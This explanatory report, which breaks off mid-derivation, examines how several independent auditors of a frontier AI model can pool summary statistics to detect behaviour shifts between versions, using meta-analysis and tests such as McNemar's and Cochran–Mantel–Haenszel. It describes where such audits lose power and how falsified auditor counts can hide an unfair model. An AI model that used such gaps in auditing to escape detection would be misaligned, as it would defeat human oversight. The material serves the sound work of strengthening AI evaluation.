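# Can independent auditors of a frontier AI model pool summary statistics and still detect behaviour shifts?

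## What do several auditors test, and what could each one send?

An audit of an AI model is an evaluation by an organisation that did not build the model. The auditor sends the model a set of prompts, then records and scores what it does. Developers keep changing their models after the first audit, through further training, new safeguards or new surrounding software, and any of these changes can have unintended effects on behaviour. Auditors therefore often compare the current version with a baseline version whose behaviour they have already described. When several auditors make the same comparison, they can in principle combine their evidence to detect a change too small for any of them to detect alone. Combining evidence is harder when they cannot share their data with each other.

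Suppose ten auditors are testing two versions of one model. Each auditor runs its own prompts on both versions and keeps the transcripts private. A transcript is the full record of one run: the prompt, the model's output, any calls to outside tools and any visible reasoning. Each auditor then sends a short report to a centre, perhaps a regulator or one of the auditors, and the centre uses the reports to decide whether the model's behaviour has changed. Statisticians would call each auditor, with its prompts, transcripts and scores, a site, and write m for the number of sites, here ten. The benchmark for the centre is the centralised test, which is the best test available to someone who holds all ten sites' data.

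Arrangements for several auditors to test the same model are only now taking shape. On 3 December 2026 the White House published commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX to each hire an external auditor by 31 December. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. If a company hires only one auditor, that auditor has nobody to pool with. But *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asked every frontier company to admit several evaluation organisations and to let them share how their conclusions differ. Those organisations would be spread over a range of risk areas, so some of them might have little to pool.

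Outside evaluation is already common. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three co-authors found 449 reports on frontier models published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. But Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard exists for a rigorous audit.

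### Why the transcripts stay at the sites

Some transcripts are dangerous to circulate. Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks may need detailed questions and answers on those subjects, and a record of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) shows attackers which prompts work. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a government post on good reporting, advises evaluators to withhold both from the public. It also warns that even harmless test questions, once public, can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the test. Holding back a small part of a test set does little good, since developers can generate similar questions from the rest.

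Contracts also restrict what auditors may share. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes parts of the company's agreements with outside testers. The agreements treat as confidential OpenAI's "Non-Public Models and outputs thereof" and any work product a tester creates by using those models. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish. Read literally, the confidentiality clause covers failure counts as well as transcripts, so two auditors under these terms would need permission even to exchange summaries.

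Auditors add restrictions of their own. At METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, only the researchers on a given evaluation can generate and see the model's completions, according to METR (2026). NIST (2026), the US standards institute, announced agreements in May that let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, often with their safeguards reduced or removed, in classified environments, where disclosure could be a crime.

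Some access to transcripts is still possible. The Canadian post distinguishes the public from trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluation networks, which may receive more information under proper controls. Companies can also agree to looser terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models. The companies could redact their own non-public information from the public report but had no right to approve it. However, this kind of access is between one company and one auditor, so it doesn't give a second auditor anything to examine.

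### What it means to detect a shift

A site first turns each transcript into a behaviour score, which is a number or label such as pass/fail or a toxicity rating from 0 to 1. A behaviour shift is a difference between the two versions in the distribution of these scores on a fixed population of prompts. The scoring must also stay fixed, because a stricter grader would make a model look worse even if its behaviour had not changed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that mostly concerns capability tests, says that evaluators who compare versions should always use the same criteria, rubrics and graders.

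*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) treats the problem for one auditor as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that both versions of the model produce the same distribution of scores. Even then, two samples will differ a little by chance, so the auditor decides beforehand what false-alarm rate to tolerate, typically 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real shift at that false-alarm rate. The detection threshold is the smallest shift that the test can detect reliably, which by convention means with 80% power.

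A pass/fail test shows how these quantities hang together. Suppose the baseline version gives a harmful answer to a share $p_0 = 0.5\%$ of prompts and the current version to $p_1 = 1\%$, and the auditor tests for a rise. Let n be the total number of observations, half from each version. For 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, the number of prompts per version has to be about

$$\frac{n}{2} = (1.645 + 0.842)^2 \, \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1 - p_0)^2} \approx 3{,}679.$$

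The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve with 5% and 20% of the area above them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, got the same 3,679 for a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and 4,670 for a test for a change in either direction. Clearing a single version takes far fewer prompts. An auditor who passes a model only if it gives no harmful answers to 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing one whose true rate is 1%.

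Few test suites are large enough for the comparison. In Kaur's simulations of the same halving, power was 14.9% with the 250 prompts of XSTest, 22.6% with the 520 of AdvBench and 59.3% with a 2,100-question part of SafetyBench. The 1% harm rate is an assumption, and the suites measure rather different things, so these figures show the effect of sample size and don't measure the suites' quality. Tests of agents, in which the model acts through tools, tend to have fewer runs because each run costs more. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compares what agents refuse in words with what they do through tools. With about 252 runs per model and condition, its detection threshold was 10 to 13 percentage points. Big shifts are much easier to find. Richter and colleagues detected changes in toxicity and translation performance with hundreds of prompts.

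If the 3,680 prompts in the pass/fail example are split evenly among the ten sites, each site has 368 and on its own detects the doubling about one time in five. The centralised test, which uses all the prompts, detects it four times in five. For scores with a given spread, the detection threshold shrinks with the square root of n, so a lone site's threshold is √m times that of the centralised test, or a little over three times for ten sites. The gap is wider for rare failures because the spread grows with the failure rate. A lone site could reliably detect a rise from 0.5% only if the rate reached about 2.8%. Sites that send reports instead of data could lose some or all of the centralised test's advantage.

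### The ladder of reports

Suppose one of the ten sites saw the baseline version fail on 2 of 368 prompts and the current version fail on 5 of 368. The table lists what the site could send, from least to most revealing.

| Report | What this site would send | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "No shift detected" | |
| p-value | 0.13 | How strong the site's evidence is |
| Mean with standard error | A rise of 0.82 points, standard error 0.71 | The size of the shift |
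| Counts | 2 of 368, then 5 of 368 | The two failure rates and the number of prompts |
| Counts by category | Cyberattacks 0, then 4; medical advice 2, then 1; with the prompts in each | Where the failures are |
| Vector of feature means | Those rates, plus average toxicity, refusal rate, answer length and so on | Behaviour outside the pass/fail score |
| Per-item scores | Every prompt's scores under both versions | Which prompts changed their result |
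| Transcripts | The full records | Anything that a new score could pick up |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. Its value depends on the method the site used. The 0.13 comes from the normal approximation, while Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small counts, gives 0.23 for the same data. A centre that receives only p-values cannot tell which method a site used unless the site adds a note.

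For a pass/fail score, a mean and its standard error are usually equivalent to a count, because the centre can use them to work out how many prompts each version was given. This doesn't work when a version never fails, which happens often in safety tests. The failure rate is then 0 and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, so the centre can't tell whether the site ran 50 prompts or 5,000.

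Someone who holds one row of the table can calculate the rows above it, provided that the list of features includes the failure rates by category and comes with the number of prompts. A higher row therefore never contains more evidence than a lower one. Kaur makes this point about single evaluations using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that relabelling or aggregating a result cannot increase the information it carries about the underlying truth. A test on a higher row can still have the same statistical power, and it is important to know when it does. How much a summary reveals about the transcripts behind it is a separate question.

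Published reports often summarise their results more than they need to. In nine public disclosures on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. The Canadian post recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a score of 83 correct answers out of 100, which is compatible with a true score from 74% to 89%. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) has a longer list of what outside evaluators should report, including the claim under test, the budget and the checks on validity, but the list omits counts and standard errors.

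### Three ways to lose power

The centre may miss a shift because the data are split among auditors, because their reports are compressed, or because of what they chose to summarise. Distinguishing these causes matters because they have different remedies.

Separation, which means only that the data stay at the sites, can be harmless by itself. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration. In it, auditors check whether a language model treats two groups of people alike, for instance whether it flags comments that mention Muslims as toxic more often than comments that mention Christians. Each auditor sends four counts: the number of prompts it ran for each group and the number the model flagged for each group. The centre adds up each count across auditors, calculates the flagging rate for each group, and subtracts one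 rate from the other. The result is exactly what a single auditor with all the prompts would get, however unevenly the prompts are spread. The same calculation gives the overall change in failure rate if the current and baseline versions of a model replace the two groups. It assumes that the auditors are honest. In one of the paper's experiments, invented counts from two of the 22 auditors were enough to make an unfair model look fair.

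Compression is the loss from sending less than the decision needs, such as a verdict instead of a p-value, a rounded mean, or a few bits. Biswas and colleagues show a case that looks mild. If each auditor had sent only the difference between its two rates, the centre would have had no group sizes to weight the differences by. With 20 auditors and prompts spread almost evenly, the 5th and 95th percentiles of those differences were 0.14 apart. With very uneven prompts they were 1.81 apart, on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors saw a disparity in the wrong direction. Neither the mean nor the median of such differences reliably recovers the true disparity.

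Auditors who measure the wrong quantity can miss a behaviour shift even if they communicate perfectly. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. In the card, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out from the published count how often a response was harmful. If the model went from one harmful response in five to four in five on the same prompts, the count would still be 4.

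If the sites' reports miss a shift, one person can look for the cause by running a test on all the scores. If that test detects the shift, the sites compressed the scores too much or the centre combined the reports badly. If it doesn't, but a test on the full transcripts does, the sites scored the wrong thing. "No loss" can therefore mean that the reports work as well as a centralised test on the scores, or as well as one on the transcripts, and a summary can meet the first standard while falling far short of the second.

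### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how much statistical power is lost when several auditors of a frontier model pool reports instead of transcripts. The closest work is by Biswas and colleagues. Their auditors share only counts, and real language models answer the prompts, but the models are small (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), the study tests fairness within one version, and it measures the error of an estimate or a wrong verdict under attack. Richter and colleagues compare versions of a model, but with only one auditor. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024), auditors generally gained accuracy by working together, but they shared their queries and the answers, and the data were tables about people, such as credit records. The evaluation protocol *DEP* (2026) keeps the correct answers on the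 test owner's server, and its experiments, with 12 models on 10 benchmarks, checked that the system was usable.

The missing experiment would divide transcripts from two versions of a frontier model among simulated auditors, then test for a shift once with all the transcripts and once with each kind of summary the auditors could send. Until someone runs it, the answer has to come from the mathematics of distributed testing and from fields such as medicine and genetics, where researchers have pooled summaries for decades because they could not pool patients' records.

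## When do summaries lose nothing?

Some summaries keep everything in the data that bears on the quantity under test. Statisticians call these sufficient statistics, a concept Ronald Fisher introduced in the early 1920s. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the statistical model, meaning the assumptions about how the scores arise. A summary that is sufficient under one model can leave out something important under another.

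The simplest model for an audit has pass/fail scores, independent results, and one failure rate per version that holds at every site. Suppose a version with failure rate p fails on two of five prompts. Each sequence with two failures, such as fail, pass, pass, fail, pass, has probability $p^2(1-p)^3$. The ten such sequences are equally likely whatever p is. Once the centre knows there were two failures, it learns nothing more about p from their order.

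The same holds for the whole audit. Let $x_0$ and $x_1$ be the numbers of failures of the baseline and current versions over all sites, with n/2 prompts per version. The probability of the complete record is

$$p_0^{x_0}(1-p_0)^{n/2-x_0}\; p_1^{x_1}(1-p_1)^{n/2-x_1},$$

so the data enter only through the two totals. The centre could even discard the breakdown by site. It should keep it, though, because it has no other way to check that the sites really share one failure rate.

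### Five sites, worked through

Suppose five sites each run 400 prompts on each version, and the true failure rate rises from 2% to 4%. Each site tests for a change in either direction at a 5% false-alarm rate. On average, one site will see 8 failures and then 16. The standard error of the difference between its two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{400}} \approx 0.0120.$$

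The true difference of 0.02 is 1.66 standard errors, and the test requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The site's power is therefore about Φ(1.66 − 1.96) = Φ(−0.30) ≈ 0.38, where Φ(z) is the share of the normal curve below z.

The centre adds up the five sites' counts and has 2,000 prompts per version. The standard error falls to

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.04 \times 0.96}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.0054,$$

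the true difference is now 3.71 standard errors, and the power is Φ(3.71 − 1.96) = Φ(1.75) ≈ 0.96. Someone who held all 4,000 transcripts and tested the same pass/fail scores would calculate the same totals and get the same 0.96.

Failure totals can lose information if the results for the two versions aren't independent, and in practice they may not be. Auditors usually run the same prompts on both versions, and the two versions often fail on the same ones. Suppose the baseline version fails on 8 prompts at one site, and the current version fails on those 8 plus 8 more, for a total of 16. Eight prompts have then changed from pass to fail, and none from fail to pass. With no behaviour shift, a prompt that changes is equally likely to change in either direction, so the chance of all eight changing in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸, which gives a p-value of about 0.008. The two totals alone,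 treated as independent samples, give a p-value of about 0.10.

A site can avoid this loss by sending four counts instead of two totals: the prompts that both versions passed, those that both failed, those that went from pass to fail, and those that went from fail to pass. The calculation above is an exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass/fail results. A similar problem arises when a site collects several responses to each prompt, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. The site would then need to report how many prompts produced no failures, one failure, two failures and so on.

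### Sites with different base rates

A site that tries to jailbreak the model will see more failures than a site that asks ordinary medical questions. Adding up their counts can make it look as if the model's behaviour shifted when it did not. Suppose a jailbreaking site has a failure rate of 20% on both versions and runs 100 prompts on the baseline version and 400 on the current one. A medical site has a failure rate of 1% on both and runs 400 prompts on the baseline version and 100 on the current one. The total rises from 24 failures in 500 prompts to 81 in 500, although neither site's failure rate changed.

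Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare groups of patients who differ in age or smoking habits. *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (Mantel and Haenszel, 1959) gave the solution that most of them still use. It is now called the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test because William Cochran had published a similar test in 1954. The test compares the versions within each site before adding up the results across sites.

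Each site sends a two-by-two table, with failures and passes for each version. For site j, let $n_{0j}$ and $n_{1j}$ be the numbers of prompts on the baseline and current versions, $n_j$ their sum, $x_{1j}$ the failures of the current version, and $t_j$ the failures of both versions together. If nothing changed, the $t_j$ failures should fall on the two versions in proportion to the prompts each received. The expected number for the current version and its variance are

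$$E_j = \frac{t_j\, n_{1j}}{n_j}, \qquad V_j = \frac{n_{0j}\, n_{1j}\, t_j\,(n_j - t_j)}{n_j^2\,(n_j - 1)}.$$

Neither formula contains the site's base rate, because the total $t_j$ has taken its place. The centre then calculates

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j (x_{1j} - E_j)\right)^2}{\sum_j V_j}$$

and reports a shift at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. For the jailbreaking and medical sites, the expected numbers are 80 and 1, which are exactly what the sites saw, so the statistic is 0.

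Here is the test on five sites with base failure rates from 0.5% to 4%. Each site again has 400 prompts per version, and the failure rate doubles at every site.

| Site | Baseline failures | Current failures | Expected if nothing changed | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.49 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2.96 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 12 | 5.83 |
| D | 10 | 20 | 15 | 7.23 |
| E | 16 | 32 | 24 | 11.29 |
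| Total | 40 | 80 | 60 | 28.80 |

The statistic is 20² / 28.80, or 13.9, well above 3.84. Only site E would have found the shift alone. Combining all the data in one table would have given 13.7, so keeping the sites separate does not weaken the result here. It also protects against false shifts when the sites split their prompts differently.

The counts are also sufficient if the update multiplies the odds of failure (the failure rate divided by the pass rate) by the same factor at every site. Given the totals $t_j$, the probability of the data then depends on that factor only through the sum of the $x_{1j}$. A centre with one table per site therefore has as much information about the factor as someone with every pass/fail score. In the table above, the factor is nearly constant, between 2.01 and 2.09.

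### When an estimate and its standard error are enough

Some behaviour scores, such as toxicity ratings, are not pass/fail, and some sites use a regression to adjust for the difficulty of their prompts. In either case a site usually reports an estimate of the shift, $\hat\delta_j$, with a standard error $s_j$. The centre takes a weighted average in which precise sites count for more:

$$\hat\delta = \frac{\sum_j \hat\delta_j / s_j^2}{\sum_j 1/s_j^2}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j 1/s_j^2}}.$$

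This is the usual method of meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. Medical researchers long assumed that it was a poor substitute for pooling individual patient records. *The strengths and limitations of meta-analyses based on aggregate data* (Lyman and Kuderer, 2005) describes two proofs that the two methods can give the same estimate. Olkin and Sampson proved in 1998 that the weighted average equals the least-squares estimate from the raw data if each study has its own average level and the treatment has the same effect in all of them. Their proof assumed independent observations with one common variance. In 1999 Mathew and Nordström extended it to studies with different variances and to correlated observations within a study. In an audit of toxicity scores, each site could have its own typical toxicity, and the centre would still get exactly the same answer as from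 the raw scores. This holds at any sample size if the weights use the true variances.

Linear models of this kind don't cover failure odds or the time until an agent makes its first mistake. In *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data*, Lin and Zeng (2010) proved more broadly that raw data can give no asymptotic gain in efficiency over summaries, for all commonly used parametric and semiparametric models. This holds if the effect is common to all studies, the nuisance parameters are distinct across studies, and the summaries come from maximum likelihood. "Asymptotic" means that the result becomes exact as the samples grow. A nuisance parameter is a quantity the analyst must estimate but isn't interested in, such as a site's base rate. Maximum likelihood picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable.

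The reason is easier to see with a picture of the likelihood. For each possible size of shift, a site can calculate how probable its data would be if it also chose the best-fitting base rate. The logarithm of that probability is a curve with a peak at $\hat\delta_j$. In a large sample the curve near its peak is almost a parabola, and $s_j$ gives its width. If every site has its own base rate, the curve for all the raw data is simply the sum of the sites' curves. The centre can therefore rebuild it from the estimates and standard errors alone:

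$$\ell(\delta) = \sum_j \ell_j(\delta) \approx \text{constant} - \sum_j \frac{(\delta - \hat\delta_j)^2}{2 s_j^2}.$$

In an audit, a common effect means a shift of the same size at every site. An update could easily break this condition, for instance if new training on code weakened only refusals about cyberattacks. Suppose the failure rate in the five-site example rises from 2% to 4% at one site and stays at 2% elsewhere. The expected total rises from 40 to 48 failures in 2,000, and the pooled test has power of only about 0.14, compared with 0.38 for a test at the affected site alone. Sharing transcripts would not improve the pooled test, which would have the same power if the centre ran it on every individual score. The centre needs a test for differences between sites, which it can calculate from the counts it already has. For shifts that vary at random around an average, Chen, Liu and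 colleagues found in *Relative efficiency of using summary versus individual data in random-effects meta-analysis* that summaries are again as efficient as raw data in large samples, but can lose appreciable efficiency in smaller ones.

Distinct nuisance parameters mean that each site has its own base rate, unconnected with the others'. The condition fails if all sites draw prompts from one shared pool and so have the same base rate. Someone with all the data could then compare one site's current results with another site's baseline results, which is impossible with a list of differences. *Evaluating Multi-Ancestry Genome-Wide Association Methods* gives a formula for the resulting gain in genetic studies. For an audit, let $c_j$ be the share of site j's runs that use the current version and c the share over all sites. The variance of the pooled summaries, relative to the variance from raw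 data, is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_j n_j (c_j - c)^2}{\sum_j n_j\, c_j (1 - c_j)}.$$

If every site splits its runs between the versions in the same proportion, the second term is 0 and the summaries lose nothing. If two sites have 1,000 runs each, and one site uses 90% of its runs on the current version while the other site uses 10%, the ratio is 2.8. The centre would then need 2.8 times as many runs to make up for receiving only differences.

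The gaps are smaller in real trials. Mathew, in *A comparison of meta-analysis using literature and using individual patient data*, reanalysed four studies comparing the cost of patients who saw a counsellor with that of patients who stayed with their general practitioner. Pooling the four cost differences gave an extra cost of 94 (standard error 17.5). A model in which each type of care had the same average cost in all four studies gave 117 (standard error 15.9). In nine trials of two anaesthetics, the standard errors were almost the same (0.099 and 0.098), although the estimates differed (0.63 and 0.68).

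Mathew labels the second analysis in each pair "individual patient data", but it uses only each study's two group means, their standard deviations and the group sizes. A site can therefore avoid this loss by sending two means instead of one difference. The centre still has to decide whether to assume that the sites share a base rate. That assumption increases statistical power if it is true, but produces false shifts like the one at the jailbreaking and medical sites if it is false.

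Other shared quantities are harder to spot. If all sites adjust for prompt length and its effect is the same everywhere, the centre can use raw data to estimate that effect once instead of site by site. Mathew concludes that with such covariates, summaries are unlikely to match raw data exactly. Slud, Vonta and Kagan (2018), in *Combining estimators of a common parameter across samples*, constructed cases where summaries lose far more. In one, two samples come from lopsided distributions with the same unknown skewness but different spreads. With only one sample, a shift in location looks almost the same as a change in skewness, and the two separate estimates together contain about 2.5% of the information in the pooled data. They propose that each study report estimates of any parameter that others might share, along with the joint variances.

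The maximum-likelihood condition requires each site to calculate a maximum-likelihood estimate. This is easy for pass/fail scores, because the observed failure rate is that estimate. A site that reports median toxicity does not meet the condition if the scores follow a normal distribution. The median is then only as precise as a mean calculated from 64% of the prompts, which would reduce a test's power from 0.96 to about 0.84. This loss occurs at the sites, before pooling. Slud and colleagues show that pooling adds no further loss in large samples for a wide class of less efficient estimators.

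Lin and Zeng's result applies to a fixed number of sites with large samples. With many small sites, errors that are negligible at each site can add up when the centre averages nonlinear statistics.

### Published summaries in cancer trials

The theorems compare summaries and raw data from the same runs. In *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis*, Tierney, Fisher and colleagues (2020) found that summaries taken from publications do worse. They used 18 cancer reviews that one British group had completed between 1991 and 2010 from individual patients' records. The reviews covered 238 trials and about 37,000 patients. For each review, they did a second meta-analysis from the trial results published by then and compared the two.

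Each treatment's effect was measured by its hazard ratio, the death rate with the new treatment divided by the death rate without it. For whole reviews, the hazard ratio from publications was on average 0.97 times the one from patients' records, which slightly favoured the new treatments. Most reviews were expected to fall between 0.86 and 1.10 times the result from patients' records, and most single trials between 0.67 and 1.36 times.

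Reviews of published data agreed best with reviews of individual patient records when the published data contained many deaths and a large proportion of the deaths in those records. Even then, the two results could differ by 10% in favour of the new treatment or 5% against it. Such an error hardly matters when a treatment cuts the death rate by a quarter or more. Tierney and colleagues suggest that researchers may need the individual records to be sure of a worthwhile benefit when the hazard ratio is between 0.80 and 0.90.

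Much of the disagreement probably came from missing data. The publications gave usable results for 127 trials, while the researchers had patients' records from 196, often with longer follow-up. The published analyses covered about 15,600 deaths, compared with about 23,800 in the records. Having fewer deaths would by itself make the standard errors about 24% larger, and they were actually around 30% larger. The published summaries were also crude. Only one trial had reported the standard error the researchers needed, and for 73 of the 127 they had to estimate the hazard ratio from a printed survival curve. However, they found no clear evidence that estimates read from curves agreed less well with the results from patients' records.

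Lyman and Kuderer had argued 15 years earlier that many advantages of individual records come from the work of collecting them, such as finding unpublished trials and updating old ones, and that summaries could include the same information. Auditors are better placed than the cancer researchers because they can agree on what to report before they run anything, and can then include every run. The cancer figures show what to expect if a centre instead collects whatever the auditors happen to publish. They come from only 18 reviews, all about survival, so the exact percentages may not carry over to failure rates.

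### Rare failures and zero counts

The most serious failures of a frontier model may be very rare. If a version fails once in 10,000 prompts, a site that runs 10,000 prompts will see one failure on average and has a 37% chance of seeing none. With five such sites, the chance that at least one sees no failures is 90%. To detect a doubling of this rate with 80% power, the auditors would together need about 235,000 prompts per version.

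A test on counts still works when one version never fails. But the log odds ratio, which most meta-analyses of pass/fail data use, is then infinite. The likelihood curve keeps rising and has no peak, so no parabola fits it. Whether a sample is large enough for Lin and Zeng's result depends on the number of failures, so 10,000 prompts with one failure is a small sample.

A common fix for a table that contains a zero is to add 0.5 to every cell. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000, and five sites each run 10,000 prompts per version. They record 0, 1, 0, 2 and 2 failures for the baseline version and 4, 3, 5, 4 and 4 for the current one, for totals of 5 and 20. Now suppose 100 smaller sites, each running 500 prompts per version, get the same totals. Five of them record one baseline failure each, another 20 record one current failure each, and the other 75 record none.

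| Analysis | Five sites | 100 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test on counts | p = 0.003 | p = 0.003 |
| Log odds ratios with standard errors, 0.5 added | p = 0.02 | p = 0.24 |
| Estimated increase in the odds of failure, 0.5 added | 3.0 times | 1.25 times |

Pooling counts gives the same answer however finely the auditors divide the prompts. Pooling estimates and standard errors still detects the shift across five sites, though less clearly, but misses it across 100. This is mostly because of the 75 small sites without failures. Their tables contain no information about whether the odds rose or fell, so the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test gives them no weight. After the repair, each becomes an estimate of exactly no change with a finite standard error, and together they pull the average towards zero. Leaving out every site with a zero would be no better, because only three of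 the five large sites would remain, with a p-value of 0.15, and none of the 100 small ones.

Geneticists have seen the same loss of power in simulations. *Guidance for the utility of linear models in meta-analysis* compared five ways to pool studies of whether a genetic variant is more common in people with a disease. Pooling log odds ratios using their standard errors lost power for variants with a 1% frequency. At higher frequencies, the five methods hardly differed unless the numbers of patients and healthy people were extremely unequal.

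The approximation behind the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test also becomes less reliable when counts are very small. StatsDirect's *Mantel-Haenszel Test and Odds Ratio Meta-analysis*, the help page of a statistics program, recommends exact results instead, especially if some categories have fewer than about 15 observations. The exact calculation needs only the same tables. If behaviour had not shifted, each of the 25 failures above would be about equally likely to come from either version, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would have a probability of 0.004.

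A site that has to adjust for prompt difficulty can't always reduce its results to one small table. It can instead send the values of its log-likelihood curve at a few dozen agreed shift sizes. The centre adds the curves point by point, and a site with no failures on one version contributes its actual curve, even if it has no peak.

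## When does combining local test statistics lose power?

A divide-and-conquer test calculates a statistic at each site and then combines them, usually by averaging or adding. *Divide-and-conquer with finite sample sizes* (2025) traces the approach to meta-analysis. Statisticians now use it mostly on datasets too large for one computer. Each part of the data yields one small summary, typically its size, an estimate and a measure of precision, and the analyst never returns to the data itself. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test and the precision-weighted average of shifts both work this way.

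Both of those lose little power because they add up quantities that are themselves sums over transcripts, or nearly so. But tests for a change in any of several behaviours square the change in each behaviour, and the result depends on whether the auditors square the changes before or after pooling them.

### Statistics that are nearly averages

Mean toxicity is an exact average over transcripts. Many other estimates, such as a log odds ratio or a regression coefficient, behave like an average plus an error that shrinks as the sample grows. When the centre averages the sites' estimates, the random part of that error mostly cancels, but the bias remains because it has the same sign at every site.

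Suppose each site overestimates the shift by 0.3 of its own standard error. If one site tests alone for a change in either direction, this bias raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%. Averaging ten such sites leaves the bias unchanged but makes the standard error √10 times smaller, so the bias equals 0.95 standard errors and the false-alarm rate rises to 16%. With 100 sites, the bias is 3 standard errors and the centre raises a false alarm 85% of the time. A bias in the other direction would hide real increases.

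Battey, Fan and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed Estimation and Inference with Statistical Guarantees*, studied regression with more predictors than observations, where the bias is severe. An auditor would face this problem when predicting the toxicity of each answer from the model version and hundreds of features of the prompt, then testing whether the coefficient for the version is zero. Ordinary regression has no unique solution here, so statisticians usually use the lasso, which penalises large coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero and pulls the rest towards zero. Small sites need a heavier penalty, so splitting the data makes this pull stronger, and averaging the sites' estimates cannot undo it.

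Battey and colleagues address this problem by having each site correct its own estimate before sending it. The site takes the residuals, which the lasso fit leaves unexplained, and adds the part associated with each predictor back to the estimate. The centre then runs a Wald test, which divides the average of the corrected estimates by a standard error and compares the result with the normal curve. They also built a score test, which fixes the tested coefficient at zero and measures how steeply the likelihood would rise if the coefficient moved. Each site corrects that slope to remove the influence of the other coefficients, then sends it to the centre, which averages the slopes.

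The correction shrinks the bias without eliminating it. If s of the d coefficients differ from zero, a site with n/m observations is left with a bias of order $s \log d/(n/m)$ at most, which equals $m s \log d / n$. The standard error of the pooled estimate is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bias is therefore negligible only if

$$m \ll \frac{\sqrt{n}}{s \log d}.$$

With a fixed total n, every additional site makes all the sites smaller and their biases larger.

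To check the theory, Battey and colleagues simulated 840 observations with 850 predictors, of which three mattered, and split them among up to 40 sites. They compared both tests with an ordinary regression on the full sample that used only those three predictors, which a real analyst would not know in advance. Power was comparable with this benchmark, and the false-alarm rate stayed near 5% as long as they did not split the data too many times. At 40 sites, with 21 observations each, the p-values had visibly drifted from the even spread they should have when the coefficient is zero. The right-hand side of the formula is only about 1.4 for these numbers, but it shows how the limit on sites grows with n, not how many sites are permitted.

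Simpler statistics can be averaged across more auditors. Chen and Peng (2018) proved in *Distributed Statistical Inference for Massive Data* that if an estimate's bias shrinks in inverse proportion to its sample size, averaging loses no precision in large samples provided that the number of auditors, m, is much smaller than √n, where n is the total number of runs. If the estimate has no bias, m only has to be much smaller than n. With 8,000 runs, √n is about 89. As a rough guide, ten auditors would be within the limit for a slightly biased estimate, but 100 auditors with 80 runs each would not.

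Battey and colleagues split one dataset at random, but auditors don't choose how their data are divided. Medical researchers who pool summaries are in the same position, and the method in *Integrative High Dimensional Multiple Testing with Heterogeneity under Data Sharing Constraints* allows the coefficients to differ between studies.

Splitting the data also destroys any interaction between observations at different sites. Battey and colleagues argue that this loses little information because the subsamples are independent. Their argument holds for their tests, which concern one coefficient at a time, but fails for a test of many behaviours at once, where the interactions between sites can contain most of the evidence.

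### A change in any of several behaviours

An update might make a model slightly more toxic, evasive or verbose, and the auditors may not know in advance which to expect. Suppose they agree to score every transcript on d behaviours. Site j calculates the difference in each mean score between the two model versions and divides it by its standard error, which gives a vector $z_j$ with d entries. To keep the algebra simple, suppose also that all sites run the same number of prompts, the scores are uncorrelated, the means are close to normally distributed, and the shift is the same at every site.

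Someone with all the transcripts would calculate the same vector from the pooled data,

$$z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_m}{\sqrt{m}},$$

and report a shift if its squared length $\|z\|^2$, the sum of the squares of its d entries, is too large. The squared length is a sensible choice when the direction of the shift is unknown. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, adapt a known result to show that no test has better power against the least favourable direction, for a shift of a given length in this Gaussian model.

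Now suppose that each site squares first and sends only the length of its own vector. The pooled squared length expands into

$$\|z\|^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \|z_j\|^2 \;+\; \frac{2}{m}\sum_{j<k} z_j \cdot z_k.$$

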